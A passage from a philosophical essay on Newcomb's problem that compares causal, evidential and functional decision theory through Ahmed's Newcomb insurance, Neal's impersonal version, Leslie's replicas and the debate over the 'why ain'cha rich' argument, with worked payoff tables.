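Here C(K) is your probability for hypothesis K, and C(K | A) is your probability for K given that you do A. Neal quotes Lewis as saying it is "essential" to use C(K) rather than C(K | A). Your act can be evidence about which hypothesis is true but can't make either one true, so Lewis doesn't count that evidence among the act's effects.

A causal decision theorist can still take the record seriously. Her unconditional probability that the box is full is 0.5 when she is evenly undecided, and it falls to 0.2 as she becomes sure that she will take both boxes, because two-boxers in the record usually found it empty. She then uses the same 0.2 to value both options, since switching to one-boxing would make her more hopeful about the box without changing what is in it. One-boxing is therefore worth $200,000 to her and two-boxing $201,000.

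In Nozick's version of this argument, a friend sits behind the boxes and can see into the opaque one but can't speak. Whatever she sees, she will want you to take both. You know this without hearing from her, so it seems you should do what she wants. Neal calls this the "You could have done better" argument, since any one-boxer could have had another $1,000.

### Newcomb insurance

Arif Ahmed designed a game called Newcomb insurance to show that this argument doesn't favour CDT. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The transparent box is empty. After choosing, but before opening the opaque box, you must bet on whether the prediction was right. If you bet that it was, you win $25 or lose $75. If you bet that it wasn't, you win $75 or lose $25.

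| Plan | Total if the predictor expected one box | Total if it expected two |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet it was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take two boxes, bet it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take two boxes, bet it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Both bets are fair when the predictor is 75 percent accurate. At 80 percent, betting that it was right gains $5 on average. EDT recommends taking one box and making that bet, a plan with an expected value of $85.

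CDT's advice depends on when you apply it. If you use it to choose a whole plan, you will never plan to bet that the prediction was right, because a plan that bets "wrong" always pays more. In both columns, taking two boxes and betting "wrong" pays $50 more than taking one box and betting "right", and taking one box and betting "wrong" pays $50 more than taking two boxes and betting "right". But once you have taken a box, you know your choice, and your unconditional probability that the prediction was right is 0.8. Under CDT, you should then bet that it was right.

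A causal decision theorist who foresees this will compare only the two plans that end in that bet. She will take one box if she thinks it more than 50 percent likely that the predictor expected her to, and two boxes if she thinks it less likely. Either way, another plan would have paid her $50 more whatever the prediction was. Ahmed admits that the same is true of someone who follows EDT, but argues that CDT's defenders can't use "You could have done better" against EDT if it also applies to them.

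Neal replies that without some fantastic technology, no predictor could be 80 percent accurate about the players who matter here. One such player uses CDT to choose between the two plans that end in betting "wrong". Taking one box pays $75 for certain. As she leans towards taking two, the probability that the predictor expected one box falls towards 0.2, and the expected value of taking two falls towards $15. She then leans towards taking one, but the probability rises towards 0.8 and the expected value of taking two rises towards $135, so she changes her mind again.

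Neal imagines she has a button that switches her choice between one box and two until a hidden timer runs out. She keeps pressing it, and her final choice depends on the exact moment of her last press, which might depend on an uncomfortable chair or a thought about dinner. Her choice is effectively random to any predictor that can't simulate her in detail. She keeps switching around the point where she thinks the two predictions are equally likely, so the predictor's hit rate for her is 50 percent.

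This objection is about belief, since it implies that a record of people who settled on an answer doesn't apply to a player who can't. It seems right about her, but it is less convincing about the player who foresees that she will bet "right", because her deliberation reinforces itself. The more she expects to take one box, the more likely she thinks it is that the predictor expected it, and the better one-boxing looks. Neal doubts that a first impression should settle a careful thinker's choice. But a player who did let it do so might be quite predictable, and Ahmed's point would apply to her.

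The conflict within CDT also depends on the transparent box holding little or nothing, and Neal shows that it disappears if the box holds more than $50. With $55 in it, taking two boxes and betting "right" pays $80 for certain. A causal decision theorist will take two boxes whatever she believes about the prediction, and once she is sure she will, betting "right" is best both in advance and when the time comes. EDT still prefers taking one box, which has an expected payoff of $85, so the theories disagree much as they do in the standard problem.

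Neal finds that EDT and CDT can agree even in Ahmed's version if the predictor simulates the player's thoughts. Taking one box and betting "right" is then the only plan that still looks best under CDT once the player is almost sure to follow it.

### The impersonal Newcomb problem

Neal also tries to show directly that two-boxing is right when predictions are statistical. He starts with the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. As far as he knows, everyone agrees that someone who enjoys smoking should smoke. Defenders of EDT can agree by using the tickle defence, since the smoker can already feel the desire. He therefore changes the story so that everyone wants to smoke equally and the lesion affects which decision rule people follow, so nothing the smoker feels before deciding reveals the lesion. EDT then seems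 to imply that she shouldn't smoke, but Neal thinks she still should.

In his impersonal Newcomb problem, the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone in a population. It fills every opaque box if most people in the population would take one box, and leaves them all empty if most would take two. You learn that the share of one-boxers is either 80 percent or 20 percent, but not which. If you start out thinking these equally likely and consider yourself typical, your own choice is evidence about the majority:

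P(box is full | you take one) = (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The same calculation gives a probability of 0.8 that the box is empty if you take both. The predictor's hit rates in your own case are therefore both 0.8, and EDT favours taking one box, even though the predictor has studied nothing about you in particular.

A record of earlier players from your own population would spoil the problem, because their boxes all had the same contents as yours. For the record to leave you guessing, it would have to cover many populations. Suppose ten people have played in each of 100 towns:

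| | Took one box | Took two boxes | Opaque boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 towns where most take one | 400 | 100 | All full |
| 50 towns where most take two | 100 | 400 | All empty |

Overall, 80 percent of one-boxers found the million, compared with 20 percent of two-boxers. Within each town, both groups found it at the same rate, and every two-boxer left with $1,000 more than the one-boxers in that town. Taking one box can't move you to a different town, so the causal argument for taking both is especially clear in this case.

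Neal thinks people find this harder to see in realistic cases because they don't know what connects their choice with other people's. If you live in Toronto, you might reason like other Torontonians because of the climate, shared genes or a book that many of you bought at the same shop. He argues that you don't need to identify the connection, because if taking both boxes would be best whatever the connection is, it is also best while you don't know.

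The best evidential answer in Neal's paper is Ahmed's reply to the philosopher John Pollock. Pollock imagined that the predictor relies on a gene, and that you can take a test to find out which variant you have. After the test you would take both boxes whatever the result, so Pollock concluded that you should take both without it. Ahmed replied that the two problems differ because your choice is evidence about what is in the box before the test but not after it. Anyone who assumes that this difference doesn't matter is already assuming that EDT is wrong.

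The same reply works for the towns. If you knew which kind of town you lived in, you could compare yourself with your neighbours, and EDT would also recommend taking both boxes. While you don't know, your choice is evidence about the town. Neal's example shows clearly what a causal decision theorist objects to in this reasoning, but someone who already accepts EDT can consistently keep her view.

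EDT can require you to refuse free information, which is odd. Suppose the gene test is free, you think the box is equally likely to be full or empty, and your decision to take the test is no evidence about your gene. Taking the test is worth $501,000 on average, because you would take both boxes afterwards, while one-boxing without it is worth $800,000. Under EDT, you should therefore refuse the test, and even pay up to $299,000 to avoid it if you had to. A follower of CDT is indifferent to a free test.

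Neal has a different objection involving the lesion that affects decision rules: EDT would have you pay for a test and then smoke whatever the result. In the version with boxes and a $500 fee, this would happen only if you were already more than 99.9 percent sure you would take one box. For most people, EDT instead makes ignorance valuable. This seems a more serious objection to EDT than the impersonal problem, because it doesn't depend on finding two-boxing obvious.

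Evidence about other people's choices can also make your own choice less informative. Neal works this out for a Prisoner's Dilemma between two embezzlers. Each can leave a payment of $1 million to the other in place, or cancel it and take $1,000. Suppose one of them has seen n similar people make this choice, half of whom left the payment in place. Her own choice then counts as one more case. If she leaves the payment, the probability that her partner does the same is higher than if she cancels it by:

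1 ÷ (n + 1)

EDT recommends leaving the payment only if this gap exceeds 0.001, so n must be below 999. If the large payment were only $10,000, nine earlier cases would make EDT indifferent. In these cases, a record of what people chose, with no forecasts in it, can lead EDT to give the same advice as CDT. A record of successful individual forecasts doesn't have this effect, because it is evidence that forecasts vary with each player's choice.

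### When the predictor models your reasoning

Under FDT, it matters whether the predictor ran your decision procedure to make its forecast. If it did, a different answer from the procedure would have changed the forecast, which wouldn't be true if the predictor had just looked up your birthplace. Both kinds of predictor can have the same hit rate in the record, so an FDT agent can't use that rate without considering how the predictor achieved it.

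This table shows the probability that the box is full, as each theory uses it to evaluate one-boxing and two-boxing. The unconditional probability that the box is full is q, and both predictors are right 80 percent of the time.

| | The predictor uses only traits | The predictor models your reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| CDT | q and q | q and q |
| FDT | q and q | 0.8 and 0.2 |

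(The CDT row assumes you are sure that you aren't yourself the model.)

FDT is attractive because it treats these predictors differently. It permits smoking in the smoking lesion problem, because the lesion would be there whatever your reasoning concluded. Following it also gets you the million from a predictor that works through your reasoning in advance. EDT permits smoking only with the tickle defence, and following CDT usually means missing the million.

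FDT uses the record as evidence about the predictor's method, so it can require a much longer record than EDT does before it recommends one box. In the earlier example, profiling that is 90 percent accurate was 980 times as likely as perfect simulation. Suppose there is no trickery and your reasoning does not affect the profile. With Mackie's large sum of $10,000, FDT then favours one box only if the probability of simulation is above 0.1, compared with 0.001 at the standard payoffs. Reaching 0.1 takes 45 correct forecasts in a row, whereas EDT recommends one box before the first forecast, because a 90 percent accurate profiler is enough for EDT to favour one box. If the simulation never fails, a single mistake rules it out, and FDT then recommends two boxes while EDT still recommends one.

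It isn't always clear whether a profile should count as a model of your reasoning. Your height and birthplace don't depend on how you reason about boxes, but an essay you wrote in defence of one-boxing may well have come from the reasoning you are using now. Statistics about other people raise a similar difficulty, because some of those people may reason as you do. In the impersonal problem, suppose 20 percent of the population take one box and you belong to a group of two-boxers who all reason in the same way. If that reasoning led you all to take one box instead, one-boxers would become the majority only if your group made up more than 30 percent of the population.

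To apply FDT to a statistical predictor, you would have to know what counts as sharing your decision procedure and how many of the people the predictor studied share it. You can't learn either from a record of forecasts and choices. Asking earlier players why they chose as they did would help, but people can give the same reasons and still reach their decisions differently.

### Leslie's replicas

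Leslie defended a related idea in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991). He imagines a perfectly symmetrical and deterministic universe in which he meets a mirror-image double who does everything he does. If he throws a stone at a bird, his double throws one too. He doesn't cause the second throw, but he can ensure it by throwing his own stone, which he calls "quasi-causing" it. The double quasi-causes Leslie's throw in the same way.

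A replica can also make its choice before the original does. Leslie supposes that Professor Laplace, who has correctly predicted Leslie's choices twenty thousand times, uses a speeded-up computer model of him. If Leslie takes the $1,000, he quasi-causes the model to have already taken a model of the $1,000. Laplace sees this and leaves the opaque box empty, so the empty box is an ordinary effect of the model's choice. Leslie therefore takes one box without supposing that anything causes an earlier event.

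Leslie answers the dominance argument by saying that a table of payoffs doesn't show whether the choices in it are connected. He illustrates this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player presses a button to confess or not. If the other player is an actor who sits opposite you and tries to copy whatever you press, your choice influences his. You could still draw up a table with four outcomes in which confessing looks better whatever the actor does. He thinks it is equally misleading to treat a replica's choice as fixed. A causal decision theorist can agree that your choice influences the actor, who responds to what you do, but deny that it influences a model that has already finished running.

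Leslie accepts that quasi-causing can be unreliable. Nozick expected everyone to take two boxes if the predictor's accuracy were 0.6, but Leslie would take one. He sees no important difference between a crude model that fails 8 percent of the time and an excellent model that fails equally often because its electricity supply is irregular. Following Lewis, he accepts that another person in the same situation can serve as a rough replica of you.

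He does not extend quasi-causation to the causes of behaviour. If you and your twin share genes that make people smoke, your smoking can quasi-cause your twin's smoking, but it can't quasi-cause either of you to have the genes or the disease that comes with them. Your choice would therefore seem unable to quasi-cause a predictor to fill the box if the predictor looks only at your genes, but able to if it first watches someone very like you choose. The predictor in Neal's groups combines these methods, since it looks up your traits but bases its forecast on what similar people did.

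Leslie applies the idea to elections too, and admits that by getting out of bed to vote for the Democrats he may quasi-cause some Republicans to get up and vote. Neal uses a similar case against EDT. A liberal voter knows that she is conscientious, that most conscientious people are conservative, and that conscientious people decide whether to vote in much the same way. Her voting would be evidence that many of her opponents will vote, so under EDT she should stay at home even if voting is no trouble. Under CDT she might have reason to vote if the trouble were small enough. EDT's recommendation seems strange, and an evidential decision theorist would struggle to explain it away, because the voter already knows the trait that she shares with her opponents.

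### Agents that learn from their own plays

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a simple agent that learns by trial and error. It is based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents that can't assign a probability to every possibility. An ordinary Bayesian agent averages over its hypotheses, but this one can leave some of them without probabilities. It values each option by the lowest expected reward that any of those hypotheses allows, and picks the option with the highest value. The researchers report that in Newcomb's problem the agent found the optimal strategy and did better than agents using classical decision theories.

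"Optimal" here means earning the most reward when the reward can depend on the agent's policy, its general rule for choosing. A defender of two-boxing can accept that a one-boxing policy earns more and still think that taking both boxes is the better act once the box has been filled or left empty. Aryal and colleagues also cite work by Bell and others (2021) on agents that learn a value for each action. These agents can settle only on policies that still look best once the agent follows them, which may not be the ones that earn most. One-boxing fails this test under CDT, because an agent sure of finding the million would gain another $1,000 by taking both boxes.

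An agent of this kind learns from its own choices and rewards, as Leslie's player does over his twenty thousand games. It doesn't have to decide whether it resembles the other players, so its success doesn't show that a person should trust a predictor's record with strangers. If the predictor learns from the agent's earlier choices, as one of Mackie's seers does, CDT could also recommend taking only one box.

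An agent's own record can still have gaps. Suppose an agent thinks it may face either an accurate predictor or a machine that never fills the box, and assigns no probability to either. The worst result from one-boxing is $0 and the worst from two-boxing is $1,000, so the worst-case rule favours two-boxing. The agent then gets $1,000 every time, whichever hypothesis is true, so it never learns which one is.

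## Whether other players' winnings show what to choose

Aryal and colleagues judged their agent by how much it earned. You could judge the people in a predictor's record the same way, because you can work out what each person won from the forecasts and the choices. Suppose 500 people took one box, 500 took both, and the predictor was right about 90 percent of each group.

| | Forecast one box | Forecast two boxes | Average winnings |
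|---|---|---|---|
| Took one box | 450 people, $1,000,000 each | 50 people, $0 each | $900,000 |
| Took two boxes | 50 people, $1,001,000 each | 450 people, $1,000 each | $101,000 |

One-boxers won $799,000 more on average. But among players whose opaque box held the same amount, two-boxers won $1,000 more. The 50 players who won the most all took both boxes, and the 50 who won nothing all took one.

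Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because the box was full for nine in ten one-boxers but for only one in ten two-boxers. If it had been full for half of each group, one-boxers would have averaged $500,000 and two-boxers $501,000.

You can't tell from the numbers alone whether to compare the totals or the columns. Suppose a hospital gives a drug mostly to patients with a mild form of a disease. Those who take it may do better overall even if it slightly harms both mild and severe cases, so a doctor should compare patients who were equally ill at the start. But if the drug works by lowering blood pressure, comparing only patients who ended up with the same blood pressure would hide its benefit.

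CDT treats the forecast like the severity of the disease, because the player's choice can't affect it. An evidential decision theorist can agree with CDT about the drug, since a doctor who prescribes it without knowing how ill the patient is learns nothing about the illness from her own prescription. But a player does learn something about the forecast from her own choice, if the record applies to her.

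More games wouldn't settle this disagreement, because both sides could have used the two hit rates and the rules to calculate the average winnings in the last column before anyone was paid.

### The argument from riches

Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain’cha Rich?*, reports that one-boxers sometimes taunted two-boxers like him with the question in his title. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price later turned the taunt into an argument, which Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out in roughly these steps:

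1. One-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better.
4. CDT therefore commits anyone facing the problem to the option that foreseeably does worse.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box. Wells warns in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that a simple version of the argument for one-boxing is circular. If "does better" means "has the higher expected return given the act", then the rule that you should choose what does better is just evidential decision theory. He thinks the argument is stronger as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers end up richer, and the proposed explanation is that only they choose rationally.

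Lewis replies that the predictor had reserved the riches for the irrational, and that the two-boxers never had the choice of a million because there was no million in the box when they chose. In the table, 450 of the 500 two-boxers found no million, and the other 50 took it. The 450 rich one-boxers took $1,000,000 when they could have had $1,001,000.

Yudkowsky rejects this last remark in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. He can imagine a being that rewards people for having a certain gene, or for always choosing the option that comes last in alphabetical order because it comes last. But Omega rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasoning. Yudkowsky concludes that you shouldn't claim to be more rational than someone if all you envy about her is her choice.

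His essay also quotes an answer from James Joyce, who imagines that a psychologist has paid $1,000,000 into the accounts of people he expected to refuse $1,000. Rachel takes the $1,000 and Irene refuses it. Rachel admits she would be better off if she were the refusing type, but says she envies Irene's options, not her choice.

Yudkowsky is right about what Omega rewards. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, agrees, and says that causal decision theorists should accept that rational people end up poorer in this problem. But Lewis's main reply doesn't depend on the predictor favouring irrationality. If Rachel had refused the $1,000 and her account had still been empty, she would have had nothing. To get Irene's million, she needed a different forecast, and CDT and FDT disagree about whether she should reason as if her choice could also determine the forecast.

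Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt Cases and the Newcomb Problem*, calls Lewis's reply the "opportunity defence" and attacks it using Frankfurt cases, which come from the debate about free will. In a Frankfurt case, someone acts by her own choice, unaware that another person would have forced her to do the same thing if she had been about to do otherwise. Defenders of such cases typically say that she had no opportunity to do otherwise but was still responsible. Ahmed argues that anyone who agrees that she had no such opportunity can't use the opportunity defence. A two-boxer who describes the case differently can still use it.

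In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow (2021) links riches to rational choice through a two-boxer's argument that the sign of rationality is creating wealth in the long run, not having it. If the contents of each box in the table are held fixed, every two-boxer got $1,000 more than she would have by taking one box. An evidential decision theorist will object to holding the contents fixed, so this argument restates the causal view more than it independently supports it.

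### Wells's fair test

Wells supports Lewis's reply with a case he calls Bluecomb, in which an observer puts the million in the opaque box if he judges that the player has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, always takes one box and usually makes $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, always takes both and usually makes $1,000. Blue is richer because of his eyes, and would have been richer still if he had taken both boxes. Wells then supposes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans brains for a property that one-boxers tend to have. He thinks one-boxers are richer because of that property, just as Blue is richer because of his eyes.

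As Wells notes, players in Bluecomb know the colour of their own eyes, so EDT also recommends taking both boxes there. Bluecomb therefore shows that being richer isn't proof of choosing well. An evidential decision theorist can accept this and still treat her own choice as evidence about the scan, because she doesn't know whether she has the property it looks for.

Wells thinks that winnings are sometimes relevant. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000, and you can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. On average, people who take it for free gain $1,000 and people who pay lose $2,000. Since both groups had the same chance of a cheque, the difference in their average winnings is due to their choices.

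His counter-case, Newcomb Coin Toss, adds a predictor and a light to this game. After the coin has settled the contents, the predictor forecasts whether you will pay for the box. It then sets the light by this rule:

| Contents | Forecast that you take it free | Forecast that you pay |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque for $6,000 | Light on | Second coin toss decides |
| Bill for $4,000 | Second coin toss decides | Light off |

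You can look at the light for free before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. Nothing you do, and nothing the predictor does, affects what is in the box. If the predictor is always right, EDT gives these values once you have seen the light:

| Light | Your choice | Chance of a cheque | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Pay $3,000 | 1 | $3,000 |
| On | Take it free | 2/3 | $2,667 |
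| Off | Pay $3,000 | 1/3 | −$3,667 |
| Off | Take it free | 0 | −$4,000 |

So a follower of EDT will pay $3,000 for the box whether the light is on or off. Before she looks, though, she values paying at −$2,000 and taking the box for free at $1,000. If she can foresee her own behaviour, she will therefore pay the $2,000 fee to avoid seeing the light, and then take the box for free. She loses $1,000 a game on average, while a follower of CDT, who looks at the light and takes the box for free anyway, gains $1,000. The same fair coin determines what is in both players' boxes, so Wells concludes that the CDT follower is richer because she chooses better.

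Refusing free information isn't enough to produce this result. Wells also considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which you can look inside the opaque box unless you pay a fee. With a 90 percent accurate predictor, EDT recommends paying up to $799,000 not to look, but its followers still end up at least as rich as followers of CDT.

With Wells's dollar amounts, Newcomb Coin Toss also requires a very accurate predictor. He repeats his calculation at 99 percent accuracy, and EDT's recommendation stays the same. But EDT recommends paying for the box only if the accuracy is above about 96.8 percent. At 90 percent, both theories recommend taking it for free. Lowering the price of the box to $2,000 restores the conflict between them at 90 percent, as long as the fee for not looking is less than $2,000.

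A defender of EDT could say that its followers lose only because they can't commit themselves in advance. If you could write "look, then take the box for free" on a card and have someone else carry out the instructions, EDT would recommend doing so. Wells replies that followers of CDT can't commit themselves either, and they still do better. This seems a good reply, because an inability that both groups share doesn't explain why one group is poorer.

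### Ahmed's reply to Wells

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed (2020) denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which Wells's main claim is true. He finds four possible problems in Wells's example and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each, though they typically have better opportunities. He also offers another case, in which the opportunities are equal and followers of CDT end up worse off.

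According to Weatherson, part of Ahmed's complaint is that the two players are in different situations when they decide whether to pay the fee. One knows that she will follow EDT after seeing the light, and the other knows that she will follow CDT, so they have different reasons to pay. A CDT follower who expected to convert to EDT before the second stage would also pay the fee.

Weatherson objects that players' expectations also differ in Newcomb's problem. A committed two-boxer thinks her opaque box is probably empty, while a committed one-boxer thinks hers is probably full. If different expectations make it unfair to compare two players' winnings, it is also unfair to compare the one-boxers and two-boxers in the first table. Ahmed's complaint may protect EDT from Wells's argument, but it is hard to see how someone who makes it can still use the argument from riches against CDT.

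### Arntzenius's bets

In 2008, the philosopher Frank Arntzenius tried to turn the argument from riches against EDT, using the bet on the Yankees and the Red Sox that Leong discusses. Suppose people make 1,000 bets on each team, and a perfect predictor tells them before each bet whether they will win it.

| | Told they will win | Told they will lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets on the Yankees | 900 bets, gain $1 | 100 bets, lose $2 | Gain of $0.70 |
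| Bets on the Red Sox | 100 bets, gain $2 | 900 bets, lose $1 | Loss of $0.70 |

The comparison reverses here as well, but the two theories' positions are swapped. EDT recommends betting on the Red Sox after either announcement, because Red Sox bettors do better by $1 in each column. Arntzenius claims that CDT always recommends betting on the Yankees, whose bettors do better overall. Whether you win depends on which bet you make, so CDT doesn't treat winning as fixed when comparing the bets.

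Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, argue that the example is subtly incoherent, drawing on the philosopher Michael Dummett's work on when someone can coherently believe that causes work backwards. They also argue that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts.

Wells accepts that the example fails and explains the mistake in terms of what the bettor knows. Before the announcement, EDT recommends the Yankees, and she expects to do better betting on them. After it, EDT recommends the Red Sox, and people who have heard the same announcement do better betting on them. The supposed loss of 70 cents comes from combining EDT's advice after the announcement with an average that was relevant only before it.

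Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, thinks Ahmed has to give up the original argument if he uses this defence. Ahmed says that an outcome is foreseeable, in the relevant sense, only on the evidence the agent has when she chooses. Schwarz replies that this amounts to judging a choice by its expected payoff given the act, which is what EDT already does. The argument from riches seemed persuasive because an onlooker who had never heard of EDT could see that one-boxers were richer, but the same onlooker would also see people who always bet on the Red Sox losing money.

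Arntzenius's claim about CDT has a separate problem. Wells calculates that CDT favours the Yankees only if the bettor is more than two-thirds sure that they will win. Suppose the predictor tells her that she will lose. If she expects to bet on the Yankees, she must expect them to lose, so the Red Sox are the better bet. If she expects to bet on the Red Sox, she must expect the Yankees to win, so the Yankees are the better bet. She can't count on always backing the Yankees, so like a follower of EDT, she would pay a small fee not to hear the prediction. Arntzenius avoids this by assuming that the bettor has no beliefs about which bet she will make.

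Schwarz argues that winnings are relevant only if everyone faced the same choice. If he invited decision theorists to dinner and offered CDT's defenders a five-star menu and EDT's defenders a choice of rotten rat meat or stale bread, nobody would judge the theories by the meals. But defenders of the theories disagree about what makes two choices the same. Ahmed counts choices as the same when people have the same information, so he can compare everyone in the first table. Schwarz requires the facts outside people's control to be the same, so he compares only people in the same column. Defenders of FDT treat even seeing a full transparent box and seeing an empty one as the same situation.

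Schwarz admits that he has no argument for his own standard that doesn't beg the question, and he thinks the other two sides have none for theirs. This seems right about the first table, where the choice of standard already determines who comes out ahead.

### A payoff that shouldn't matter

Weatherson gives another reason not to choose between EDT and CDT by their followers' winnings. In his game, only you see how a fair coin lands. You then say "up" or "down", and a demon that has very accurately predicted your plan tries to guess the coin from what you said. You get these payoffs:

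| Coin | What you say | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

Everyone should say "up" after heads. After tails, EDT recommends "down", because the demon will probably have foreseen this and guessed tails, which gives you 44. If you say "up" after both, the demon learns nothing and guesses at random, so you get only 34 on average after tails. A version of CDT that Gallow defends still recommends "up" after tails. People who follow this version average 127 over the whole game, while those who follow EDT average 42.

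Most of that difference comes from the payoff of 400, which you can get only after heads. If it were less than 60, EDT's followers would be richer. Changing it wouldn't affect what either theory recommends after tails, the only case in which their recommendations differ. Weatherson thinks the game shows how comparisons of wealth can favour either theory for reasons unrelated to the disputed choice, and he doesn't count it as an argument against EDT.

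### Judging theories by their success

Greene thinks success should decide between decision theories, provided you are clear about what you are testing. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist who gives people different treatments and controls for everything else. To test acts, you would hold the prediction fixed and vary only whether people take one box or both, and two-boxers would always get $1,000 more. To test decision theories, you would vary the theory people follow before the predictor examines them. People whose theory recommends taking one box would then usually get the million.

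You could also compare one-boxers with two-boxers without controlling for the forecast, as in the totals of the first table. Greene says this measures a correlation, not a causal effect, but he doubts this would trouble an evidential decision theorist. He prefers to test theories, because it would be odd if being rational made people do worse once you remove differences in their beliefs, abilities and luck.

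This doesn't vindicate EDT, because when the boxes are transparent, its followers take both, just as followers of CDT do, and usually leave with only $1,000. Greene's test also favours smoking in the smoking lesion problem, since adopting a theory on which you shouldn't smoke wouldn't prevent the lesion.

Greene doesn't think anyone has found a fully satisfactory theory of this kind. David Gauthier proposed that you should carry out a plan if it was best to adopt it at some earlier time, but he didn't specify which time. Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" sticks to resolutions she has actually made, which doesn't help if she first hears about the predictor after it has filled the boxes. Under Christopher Meacham's theory, you should do what you would have committed yourself to before you had any evidence. On a causal reading, that commitment depends on how confident you would have been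 then that the predictor hadn't yet made its forecast. Greene suggests that FDT might solve this problem.

His test has to start when a person can adopt a theory and still affect the forecast. He says that if the predictor made its forecast before she was born, the experiment would measure the success of whatever produced her, not how rational she is.

An ordinary record isn't an experiment of this kind, because nobody assigned the players their theories. Suppose one predictor reads people's reasoning and another looks only at where they were born, and both have produced the payoffs in the first table. You then persuade 500 randomly chosen people to become committed one-boxers before the next forecast. The first predictor might fill about 450 of their boxes, but the second would fill only about 250, because persuading people doesn't change where they were born.
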